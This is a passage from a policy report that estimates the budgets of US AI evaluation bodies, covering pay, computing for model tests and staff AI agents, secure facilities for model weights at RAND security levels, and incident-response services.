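| **Total** | **$59.2 million** | **$84.0 million** |
| **Total per post** | **$592,000** | **$456,000** |

The cost per post is nearly the same in both estimates. IFP's total is $25 million higher because it includes 84 more posts. Those posts alone cost more than $25 million, but CNAS allows more for contracts, which narrows the gap. At IFP's rates for overheads, contracts and computing, CNAS's 100 posts would cost $44.4 million a year instead of $59.2 million.

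IFP's additional 10 per cent for overheads may count some costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers NIST's internal running costs. Removing it would lower the total to about $76 million. But a young body with unusual security needs may well have proportionally higher running costs than the rest of NIST. The $6.5 million would be reasonable as an allowance for that, but IFP did not describe it as one.

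UK AISI offers a rough check on both estimates. Its £66 million for 2025/26, divided by an estimated 110 to 117 staff, comes to £564,000 to £600,000 per person, or roughly $760,000 to $800,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate. This is well above either American estimate, though it excludes the institute's supercomputers and includes its grants to outside researchers. The comparison suggests that the contracts budget should be closer to the CNAS figure than to IFP's, at least for a body that is supposed to fund research as well as test models.

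Neither estimate includes repayments to the Technology Modernization Fund. By 1 November 2025, the fund had transferred almost 60 per cent of CAISI's award and NIST had repaid 20 per cent, according to Egan and colleagues. They could not establish which account the repayments came from. If the money comes from CAISI's own budget, repaying $2 million a year would use funds that could otherwise pay for almost six posts.

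### Testing the pay assumption

Most American civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and ten steps in each. IFP's $195,200 is the top step of the top grade for Washington in 2025, and CNAS's $190,000 is just below it. Both estimates apply one salary to everyone, which, as IFP acknowledges, overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

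These errors can nearly cancel out. In the CNAS table, paying the 20 people in operations, legal and other posts $120,000 instead of $190,000 would save $2.5 million, while paying the 20 evaluation and AI scientists $250,000 would add $2.2 million. The flat rate is therefore accurate enough for a first estimate of the total, but a body that used it to set salaries would overpay its administrators and struggle to hire scientists.

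The main difficulty is the legal limit on pay. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers. Paying that much requires special posts outside the ordinary scale, which IFP expects CAISI to use for senior researchers and team leaders. The America First Policy Institute also blames slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require recruits to sell investments that conflict with their new job. For a researcher who holds shares in an AI company, having to sell them could matter more than the salary. The America First Policy Institute proposes a separate hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists.

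Paying the CNAS body's 20 scientists $500,000 each would add $11.2 million a year at the usual multiplier. That overstates the increase, because overheads such as office rent don't rise with pay. If only benefits rise with salary, the increase is $8.1 million. The body couldn't pay these salaries without a change in its legal powers. Until then, contracts with universities and specialist companies are one way to use people who won't work for federal pay, which is another reason to look closely at the contracts line.

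Both estimates use 2025 pay rates, but pay rises every year. With annual increases of 3 per cent, the CNAS staff bill would grow from $34.2 million to $37.4 million in 2028. If the proposed budget for a five-year programme leaves out these increases, the body running it will have to cut about three posts a year to stay within budget.

Other countries should start from their own pay scales. A British or Canadian estimate that converted $342,000 into local currency would still reflect American salary and health insurance costs.

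### Testing the computing assumption

An evaluation body needs computing to run both the models it is testing and the AI agents its staff use. These agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing code and analysing results. The CNAS and IFP estimates each combine the two uses in a single line for computing. Buying secure machines belongs in the set-up budget, but electricity, maintenance and rented computing are annual costs.

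The cost of testing a model depends on the number of tasks, runs per task and scaffolding setups, and on the price of a run. If the Model Testing Office runs each of 200 tasks five times with each of three setups, testing one model takes 3,000 runs. At $50 a run, that costs $150,000 per model, or $3 million a year for 20 models. At $200 a run, the same programme costs $12 million a year, more than twice what CNAS or IFP allows for all computing. The price of a run is therefore worth measuring before anyone sets the budget. A pilot of 100 runs would cost between $5,000 and $20,000 at these prices.

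An evaluation body that budgets for falling prices without allowing for longer tests is likely to run short of money. The research group Epoch AI found that the price per token, the unit of text by which companies charge for their models, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for the same level of performance. At that rate, the Office's $3 million programme would cost less than $300,000 two years later if it only repeated the same tests on models of the same ability. But an evaluation body exists to test the newest models, which are seldom cheap. It also has to replace easy tasks with harder ones, and a task that takes an agent a week uses far more tokens than one that takes an hour.

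Staff use of AI is growing much faster than either estimate allowed for. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, more than the loaded cost of employing the researcher at CAISI would be. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, one person would use up the whole CNAS computing budget in 217 working days.

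The investor Tunguz, working from OpenAI's data, put the median OpenAI researcher's computing use at $14 a day in late March 2026. By mid-August it was more than $600, as Fortune (2026) also reported, and three months later OpenAI published the figure of $2,400. The CNAS estimate allows $50,000 a year for computing per post, or $200 a working day. That was 14 times the median researcher's use in March but only a twelfth of it by November, so an assumption that looked generous when CNAS published it was out of date within a year.

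In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines to the company's figures. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median cost per researcher to almost $10 million a day, which no company could pay. The trend therefore can't continue for long, and extending it is not a sound way to set a public budget.

There is reason to expect a public body to spend less than OpenAI, whose researchers build AI systems, which probably takes more computing than writing tests and reports. But OpenAI supplies its own models, so its researchers' use costs it less than the list price, while a government would pay the list price or a negotiated discount. Heavy use is also no longer limited to researchers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study mainly by OpenAI staff, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the company's median researcher produced more than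 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. A computing budget that covers only technical staff may therefore leave out a growing part of the cost.

AI agents could also reduce the number of people a body needs. Tunguz reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. If agents did comparable work for an evaluation body, it might not need all of the 70 posts that IFP assigns to building tests and writing standards. At the CNAS rate, spending $600,000 on AI would break even if it replaced about 1.75 posts.

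OpenAI's own results are uneven, however. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. An evaluation body needs people to catch those failures, because an error in a test could lead a government to the wrong conclusion about a dangerous model. These figures do not justify cutting the headcount in a proposal. A body can instead try the agents on its own work and, if they prove reliable, move money from unfilled posts to computing.

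IFP's method sets computing at 8 per cent of staff cost plus overheads, so a pay rise increases the computing budget even if every test costs the same. If agents replaced a third of the staff, the formula would cut the computing budget by a third when the body needed more computing. Estimating computing for test runs and staff use separately avoids this problem.

### How much each assumption matters

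The table below changes one assumption at a time. When pay or headcount changes, contracts and computing stay at their published amounts in the CNAS estimate but rise and fall with staff cost in IFP's, as its method requires. The last two rows add the cost of staff use of AI to the existing computing budget. They cover the 65 specialists and scientists in the CNAS table and the roughly 119 posts in IFP's first three workstreams, for 250 days a year.

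| Assumption | CNAS total | Change | IFP equipped total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $59.2 million | – | $84.0 million | – |
| Average salary of $250,000 | $70.0 million | +$10.8 million | $107.6 million | +$23.6 million |
| 20 per cent fewer posts | $52.4 million | −$6.8 million | $67.2 million | −$16.8 million |
| 20 per cent more posts | $66.0 million | +$6.8 million | $100.8 million | +$16.8 million |
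| AI use of $600 a day | $69.0 million | +$9.8 million | $101.9 million | +$17.9 million |
| AI use of $2,400 a day | $98.2 million | +$39.0 million | $155.4 million | +$71.4 million |

A salary of $250,000 is close to the most a federal body could pay everyone, so the pay row is an upper limit. Headcount can vary more than the table shows, because it depends on which tasks the government wants done. Just choosing IFP's equipped version over its limited one raises the number of posts from about 57 to 184.

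The range for computing is the widest, and OpenAI's median rose from below that range to the top of it in less than eight months. Neither end is a good forecast for a public body. A more practical approach is to set a daily allowance for each specialist and publish it with the budget. An allowance of $200 would add $3.3 million a year to the CNAS estimate and about $6 million to IFP's. After six months, the body could compare the allowance with its bills and, before the next budget, ask for more money or move some from another line.

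## Estimating set-up costs: secure computing and premises

A body that wants to test the most sensitive models on its own machines must first pay for computers, a building that can power and cool them, protection against foreign intelligence services, and people to prepare the site. In mid-2025 FAS estimated that an enlarged CAISI, which it calls CAISI+, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run after that. The low end of the set-up estimate equals the high end of the annual estimate, and is about ten times the $15 million that, by IFP's count, CAISI had in FY2026.

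### The estimate for CAISI+

Both ranges are for what FAS calls the recommended implementation level, which would have separate directorates for evaluation, research and emergency response, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Even a minimal version would need much more money than CAISI receives now.

FAS would put 40 to 60 per cent of staff in technical research (including evaluations), 25 to 35 per cent in security operations, 10 to 15 per cent in policy and strategy, and 15 to 20 per cent in support. Security operations include attacking models' safeguards, testing for weapons risks and protecting the centre itself, so the share doesn't show how many people would guard the site.

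The midpoints of these shares add up to 110 per cent. When the shares are scaled down to total 100 per cent, research and security operations make up about 73 per cent of staff. If those are the technical posts, CAISI+ would employ 110 to 206 people, at a running cost of roughly $609,000 to $752,000 per person. The CNAS estimate, which has no budget line for a highly secure site, comes to $592,000 per post.

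FAS divides the work into four phases:

| Months from the start | Main work |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Get interim access to classified computers at Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories; begin security research and procurement for the secure site; find initial money; agree emergency access with developers |
| 6–12 | Put special hiring powers in place; sign agreements with other agencies; set up a reporting line to the National Security Council |
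| 12–18 | Begin building the secure site; start all three directorates' work; recruit the technical staff |
| Over 18 | Reach full capacity in evaluation, emergency warnings and research |

FAS expected full capacity by early 2027 if work began at once. If the same steps started in January 2027, construction would begin in the first half of 2028, and the facility would reach full capacity in the second half of that year at the earliest. The directorates' regular work also begins in the first half of 2028, so the first evaluations would have to run elsewhere.

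The centre would report to Congress annually, the National Academies would study its scientific rigour, and the Government Accountability Office would review it three years into its five-year authorisation. If construction began in month 15 and took two years, that review would take place before the site had tested any models.

Setting up the centre and running it for five full years would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion. Spending in the first five years would be lower, because the centre would take at least 18 months to build up. FAS suggests that a foundation could provide extra money if Congress provides too little.

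### Why attackers want model weights

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, someone who steals a model's finished weights avoids paying for the training, data and research behind it. Training alone cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing to run it, and can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

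A body that hosts a model therefore becomes a target too. Some tests also use secret material, such as information on nuclear weapons design, which FAS considers a further incentive for attackers.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps the defender because nobody can memorise them and copying them out takes time. If the hardware limits all data leaving the room to 100 kilobytes a second, more than 15,000 words of test results can still leave each second, but copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 231 days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such limits. Some thought them very useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would hinder legitimate work.

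RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The lowest, SL1, has little relevance to a body that holds advanced models.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Good standard practice throughout; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software; guarded or locked data centres; two independent layers of defence |
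| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; encryption of weights while in use; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an SL5-level attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. FAS recommends SL5 for the core of CAISI+.

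One reason to question that choice is that RAND's 32 interviewees agreed on the lower levels but not on SL4 and SL5. Their opinions ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either view is right, much of the money for an SL5 site would be wasted.

A thief can steal whichever copy of a model has the weakest protection. When IFP published an essay proposing a national programme to reach SL5, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A foreign intelligence service that wanted such a model would try to steal it from the developer, however well the government guarded its own copy. An SL5 site would still protect secret test material, and a site that held several companies' models would be a more valuable target than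 any one of those companies. A proposal should therefore list the models and data the site would hold, and compare the site's security with that of the developers who supply them.

### What a highly secure site needs

Thiergart and Tzfati belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. Their draft standard is written for companies that train models, but it is also a useful list of what anyone building a secure facility has to buy. Under the draft, the building follows the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US standard for rooms used to handle the most secret intelligence. It has double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, shielding to prevent information leaking through radio signals, and conditioned power. The computers have no connection to outside networks. Links between sites pass through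 two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. People work in pairs in the restricted area.

A government centre has an advantage over companies in vetting staff because it can use government security clearances, although recruits may wait months for them. Thiergart and colleagues propose a five-tier vetting system as the closest that companies can get to these clearances, and they are unsure that it is enough.

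According to the draft, commercial AI chips fall short of SL5. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so walls, guards and isolation have to make up for what the chips lack, which raises the cost of the building.

It is not certain that anyone can build such a site on FAS's schedule. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a purpose-built site could now reach SL5 with proven technology if it ran only finished models. The site would need limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The Task Force's target is for leading AI companies as a whole to reach SL5 in 2028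 or 2029.

RAND's design only partly suits an evaluation centre. The centre mostly runs finished models, but its staff constantly change the scaffolding and write new tests, and fixed software would slow both tasks. Staff could develop tests on an ordinary cluster with an open-weight model and move them to the secure site in batches, but the centre would then have to pay for two sets of computers.

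Official guidance is still unsettled. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, analyzes threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. A body that signs a building contract now may have to change the design later, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards. Funding a design study first, and releasing the construction money once the requirements are firm, would limit the risk.

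### Pricing the computers and the building

FAS takes its cluster size from other researchers' estimate that verifying and evaluating advanced models would need 128 to 512 state-of-the-art graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Training needs far more. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000.

NVIDIA sells its current Vera Rubin GPUs in racks of 72. Two racks hold 144, enough for the smaller cluster. The larger cluster needs eight racks, though a buyer might reasonably accept seven, which hold 504 GPUs, to save the price of the eighth.

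That price is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million a rack for the largest cloud companies, including $55,000 for each GPU. Bernstein expects a higher price of $9.1 million (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*). An industry source told Tom's Hardware of quotes between $5 million and $7 million, but warned that some quotes in circulation leave out a proper warranty. A government centre that orders two racks has little bargaining power, so the low quotes are a poor basis for its budget.

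Buildings add substantially to this cost. Bernstein's analysts, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), put physical infrastructure at $2.5 million for each rack of the previous generation. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical large data centre, per gigawatt of server power, at $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for buildings, power and cooling, or 47 cents for every dollar of equipment. That ratio may be too high for Vera Rubin racks, because expensive memory has raised their price without requiring a bigger building. But both figures come from very large projects and may be too low for a small site, which has to buy its own power connection and cooling plant for a handful of racks.

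The table uses the $7.8 million price. It also assumes that ten engineers and security specialists prepare the site for 18 months, at CNAS's rate of $342,000 a year.

| Item | Two racks (144 GPUs) | Eight racks (576 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $7.9 million | $31.7 million |
| Rest of the racks | $7.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Ordinary building, power and cooling | $5–7 million | $20–29 million |
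| Staff before opening | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| **Total before special security** | **$26–28 million** | **$88–97 million** |
| Protection to SL5 | Needs a quotation | Needs a quotation |

If the small cluster is paired with FAS's lowest set-up figure, $155 million, the costs in the table account for about a sixth of the total and leave roughly $127 million to $129 million. If the large cluster is paired with the highest figure, $275 million, they account for about a third and leave roughly $178 million to $187 million. The remainder has to cover offices, storage, recruitment, evaluation software and contingencies as well as special security, so it is not an estimate of what SL5 would cost.

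Real prices are hard to find because few comparable buildings exist. IFP's essay found no existing facility that could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a determined state. FAS compares its figures with the cost of building ordinary DOE supercomputing facilities, which is $400 million to $600 million. CAISI+ would cost less than half as much but have a far smaller computer, which again suggests that chips are the smaller part of the cost.

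The number of GPUs is a weak specification because a 2026 chip does much more work than a 2024 one. The size of the largest model to be tested and the number of tests to run at once are better starting points. If one model's tests fill the cluster, a second developer releasing a model that month has to wait.

Racks also wear out or become outdated. Replacing them every five years would cost an average of $3.1 million a year for two racks and $12.5 million for eight, and this expense belongs in the operating budget with electricity and repairs. The eight-rack figure is two and a half times what CNAS allowed for all computing.

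### Using the national laboratories

The laboratories are already part of FAS's plan, which combines a small SL5 site for the most sensitive work with a larger pool of DOE computing for the rest. FAS expects NIST to use its existing relationships to get interim access within six months. Even if the site were built, CAISI+ would need secure rooms and computers at DOE or the Defense Department in the long run, because there is some top-secret work that the Commerce Department "cannot originate".

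Running Oak Ridge's supercomputing facility costs about $200 million to $300 million a year, according to FAS. A 2 per cent share would be worth $4 million to $6 million. This is only a rough guide, because Oak Ridge mainly serves open science, and classified computing probably costs more.

The laboratories' security limits what a body can test there. A site that can hold weapons data may still lack the protection a developer wants for its model weights. The body can then test open-weight models and older closed ones, but not the newest closed models. It also has to share the machines, so its agreement with the laboratory should guarantee computing time at short notice.

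The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified tests of models' cyber abilities. These contractors already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the added cost should be manageable. However, a centre with secure offices may still lack a secure GPU cluster, and the checks would take time. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Spending a week installing a model on an isolated computer would use almost a quarter of the full 30 days.

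### Using a national research computer

A national research computer is shared equipment for scientists, usually at universities. In 2023 a US government task force proposed one that would cost $2.6 billion over six years (Stanford HAI, *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource*, 2023). One per cent of that would be $26 million, or about $4.3 million a year.

Researchers at Stanford's HAI institute found that federal computers cost a seventh as much as subsidised commercial cloud computing when in continuous use. Evaluators, however, work in bursts. If a machine costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, one that is idle six days out of seven is no cheaper per hour of use than the cloud. Sharing it with scientists keeps it in use and preserves the saving.

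A machine open to academics and students is suitable for testing open-weight models and developing new tests, but not for handling a company's secret weights or classified questions. An evaluation body can start quickly if its government already has such a machine, as Britain's does, but building one just for evaluation makes no sense at these prices.

### Testing inside the developer's own systems

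The cheapest option is to leave the model weights with the developer. The body then needs staff to negotiate access and adapt its tests to each company's systems. Five such staff would cost $1.7 million a year at CNAS's rate, and set-up would cost almost nothing. Work can begin as soon as the developer agrees.

The drawback is that the developer controls the machines. It may see the test questions, so the tester can't use classified ones and the developer could prepare for the next round. The tester also has to trust that the model being tested is the one customers will get.

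Confidential computing could reduce both problems. It runs code in a sealed area of the chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the two sides could allow only code that both had approved, keep their data hidden from each other, and check that the same weights run in the test and in public use. The report focuses on tests between countries and warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

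When a test runs at a company's site, the developer has physical access to the chips, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The method may be good enough for commercially sensitive questions, but not for nuclear secrets. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. The research costs little compared with a building, and success would reduce the number of tests that need one.

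### Comparing the choices

| Choice | Cost | Delay | What the body cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SL5 site | $155–275 million to set up all of CAISI+ | More than 18 months | Agents that need the live internet; models too large for the cluster |
| National laboratories | About $4–6 million a year for 2 per cent of a facility like Oak Ridge | Up to six months for interim access, on FAS's plan | The newest closed models, unless developers accept the security |
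| National research computer | About $4.3 million a year for 1 per cent of the 2023 US plan | Short if one exists, years if not | Closed models' weights; anything that needs classified data |
| Developer's systems | About $1.7 million a year for five staff | As long as the access agreement takes | Anything that needs questions the developer must not see |

Only the dedicated site allows a body to combine a new closed model's weights with classified test material under its own control. The case for building one therefore depends on how many tests need both. A body could count these tests from its test plan before requesting funds. If a $155 million site lasts ten years, the set-up cost is more than $5 million per test at three such tests a year, and about $500,000 at 30 a year.

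An evaluation body could also share a secure site with other users and pay only part of the set-up cost, though they would have to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency. IFP's essay recommends a feasibility study and then small pilot sites, paid for or run by the Defense Department or DOE, that run models but don't train them. These sites could serve as emergency storage for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars, but an evaluation body needs something closer to a pilot site.

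The Model Testing Office's invented set-up budget of $30 million looks small against these figures. Two racks would take $15.6 million of the $20 million it set aside for secure computing. An ordinary building with power and cooling would take $5 million to $7 million of the $8 million for premises, leaving $1 million to $3 million for offices and special construction. The Office could buy a small cluster to run open-weight models and develop its tests, but to test a new closed model it would have to work on the developer's machines or in somebody else's secure building.

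## Costing incident response

Published budgets for AI bodies either leave out incident response or include it in a larger total. An analyst can still estimate its cost by dividing the work into services, counting the posts each one needs, and comparing the result with what bodies doing similar work in cybersecurity and transport spend. At CNAS's rate of $342,000 a post, a basic incident-response service would add about $10 million a year to the budget of an evaluation body that already employs AI experts. A fuller service with its own investigation board could cost more than $25 million.

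### Four services, five proposals

Incident response involves at least four services, and their costs rise for different reasons.

| Service | Purpose | Main cost driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting desk | Receives and sorts reports of failures, misuse and near misses | Share of reports that experts have to check |
| Round-the-clock assessment team | Judges within hours how serious an incident is | Number of seats staffed at all hours |
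| Threat-sharing network | Passes warnings between companies and agencies | Number of members, and who pays for the secure systems |
| Investigation board | Establishes afterwards what went wrong | Number of investigations at once |

American policy researchers have proposed two kinds of reporting office. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to handle reports of dangerous new abilities in AI models. The AI Action Plan calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board to investigate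 incidents, and FAS includes an emergency-response directorate in its plan for CAISI+.

| Proposal | Service | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting hub (Croxton and colleagues) | Reporting desk | $10–25 million a year |
| Early-warning office (Federation of American Scientists) | Reporting desk | $8 million a year at first |
| CAISI+ emergency directorate (FAS) | Assessment team | None of its own; part of the $67–155 million a year for CAISI+ |
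| AI-ISAC (AI Action Plan) | Threat-sharing network | None |
| AI Security Review Board (Egan and colleagues) | Investigation board | None |

None of the five appears to have received an appropriation.

### The reporting desk

The cheapest comparable system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing from September 2025, puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year. NASA expects up to 126,000 reports, or $24 each. It runs a similar system for railways, and the same filing puts that contract at about $3 million a year too, but with only 4,000 expected reports, or $750 each. Reporting systems have fixed costs, so the cost per report depends mostly on how many people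 use them.

Both prices are too low for AI incidents. Airlines collect 85 per cent of the aviation reports through their own systems and forward them electronically, so they pay for much of the intake. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the ASRS database, and ASRS passes accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). ASRS analysts remove names and look for patterns, but a report that a model can help design a pathogen needs a biologist and someone who can run the model.

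ASRS is a better guide to winning people's trust. NASA has no power to punish a pilot, and the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST as host partly because it isn't a regulator either. They also want legal protection for employees who report their own companies. Such protection costs little, but without it even a well-funded desk may receive few reports.

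The early-warning office would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. At $342,000 a post, its $8 million would pay for about 23 people, who would work roughly 1,000 person-weeks a year. That allows one person-week per report if there are 1,000 reports and ten if there are 100, enough to check some of them properly. The Federation of American Scientists also wants six working groups, led by other agencies, to verify threats and plan responses, but the $8 million doesn't cover them. The proposal relied in part on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the office would now need a new law or have to depend on voluntary reports.

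The estimate for the reporting hub has a weaker basis and is useful only for judging scale. Its lower bound of $10 million is what Congress first gave the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test models. Its upper bound of $25 million is adjusted down from the $73.9 million that a mandatory programme for reporting cyber incidents received in FY2024. Croxton and colleagues note that this programme also has to write regulations, which is a good reason to go lower, but they don't explain why they chose $25 million.

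Counting tasks gives a firmer estimate. If a desk receives 500 reports a year and spends four hours reading and sorting each one, that takes 50 person-weeks. If one report in ten also needs two weeks of expert checking, the total is 150 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, the desk needs four posts, which cost $1.4 million. If half the reports need checking, it needs 13 posts, which cost $4.4 million. Doubling the number of reports that need no checking would add only about one post, so clear rules on which reports need expert checking save more than a better reporting form.

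### The round-the-clock assessment team

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. The Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Budget Highlights* (2025) defines a full-time equivalent as 2,080 paid hours a year, but someone who works 44 weeks covers only 1,760 of them. Shifts also have to overlap so that the person leaving can brief the person arriving. With three shifts a day and half an hour for each handover, the seat needs another 548 hours a year.

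| What the calculation includes | Posts for one seat | Annual cost at $342,000 a post |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only | 4.2 | $1.44 million |
| Eight weeks a year of holidays, illness and training | 5.0 | $1.70 million |
| The same, plus half-hour handovers | 5.3 | $1.81 million |

Five posts, or $1.71 million, is a sensible budget for one seat if staff cover the handovers with overtime. A 10 per cent premium for night and weekend work, paid on five salaries of $190,000, would add $95,000.

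One duty officer can't judge both a cyberattack and a biological threat. Staffing three seats at all hours, for cyber, biology and model behaviour, would take 15 posts and cost $5.1 million. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement, in which its Response Operations Center is open 24 hours a day while investigators are on call and travel when needed. An AI body could do the same with the biologists and security specialists it employs to test models. It could save more by staffing its own seat for 12 hours on weekdays and paying another agency's operations centre to answer the phone the rest of the time. The weekday seat would take 1.8 posts and cost about $600,000. However, a night officer who knows nothing about AI might fail to recognise a serious report.

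CAISI+ would need a strong assessment team because its warnings would go to the top of the government. FAS wants the CAISI+ director to be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the authority to put threat assessments in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and to call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. These powers cost almost nothing, but the staff who can establish the facts quickly enough for a warning to be worth sending are expensive. On FAS's schedule, the director would get direct access to the president before the centre recruits most of its technical staff. FAS also suggests building up evaluation first and full emergency response later, so a budget shortfall would probably affect the emergency team most.

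The team also needs practice. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure, ran two exercises for AI incidents in 2024. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and observers from four other countries, according to Egan and colleagues. Two such exercises a year would cost about $280,000 in staff time if three people spent six weeks preparing each one. The other participants' employers would pay for their employees' time.

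### The threat-sharing network

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) let companies in an industry warn each other and the government about threats to their computers. Companies usually run them, with government support. Egan and colleagues want AI developers to join the AI-ISAC alongside the infrastructure operators envisaged in the Action Plan, since developers would often be the first to notice an incident. Large developers can afford membership fees, but a small water utility may not be able to. The FY2026 Homeland Security bill restored public funding for a similar centre for election offices, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The government's share of the cost therefore depends largely on how many members need free access.

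Members also need legal protection, because companies won't share information if their lawyers advise against it, however good the secure platform is. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 kept information that companies gave the government out of lawsuits and public-records requests, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress had not renewed it a month later.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known software flaw a number, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. A small central team at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs it with money from CISA. According to CISA, 453 other organisations around the world share the work of assigning numbers. The contract price excludes those organisations' staff costs and most of the analysis, which NIST does in a separate database. An AI catalogue that had to investigate its own entries would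 cost more.

Even the size of the CVE contract is unclear. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found about $40 million awarded for the project in 2024, while The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. The larger figure may cover more than one year, so estimating an annual cost from either number requires checking the contract's dates.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that funding for the CVE catalogue would run out the next day. That night, CISA took up an option to extend the contract by 11 months (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The service never stopped, as CISA later pointed out, but the thousands of organisations that rely on the catalogue had only a day's notice that it might. An AI network that depends on a yearly contract would run the same risk. Requiring the agency to decide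 on renewal six months before the contract ends would cost nothing.

CISA's budget is a poor guide to the total cost of a network because much of it buys technology to protect federal networks. The FY2026 bill provided $2.6 billion. CISA had about 3,700 positions before the latest proposed cuts, so the budget works out at roughly $700,000 per position, more than twice the NTSB's figure. Individual programmes are better comparators. In its FY2027 budget request, CISA expected that a $19.3 million cut would mean about 240 fewer security tests for infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or about $80,000 per test. An AI body might expect to pay a similar sum to check whether an attack on one power company would work on another.

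Recent cuts at CISA affect what an AI network would have to pay for. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reported in August that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had left since President Trump returned to office. CISA's acting director planned to hire 300. The White House then proposed a further cut for FY2027. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) puts it at about $707 million, while Cybersecurity Dive puts it at $386 million and 867 positions. The two figures probably measure the cut from different starting points. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, warn of about 900 more layoffs, though CISA planned to cut 301 positions that were already vacant.

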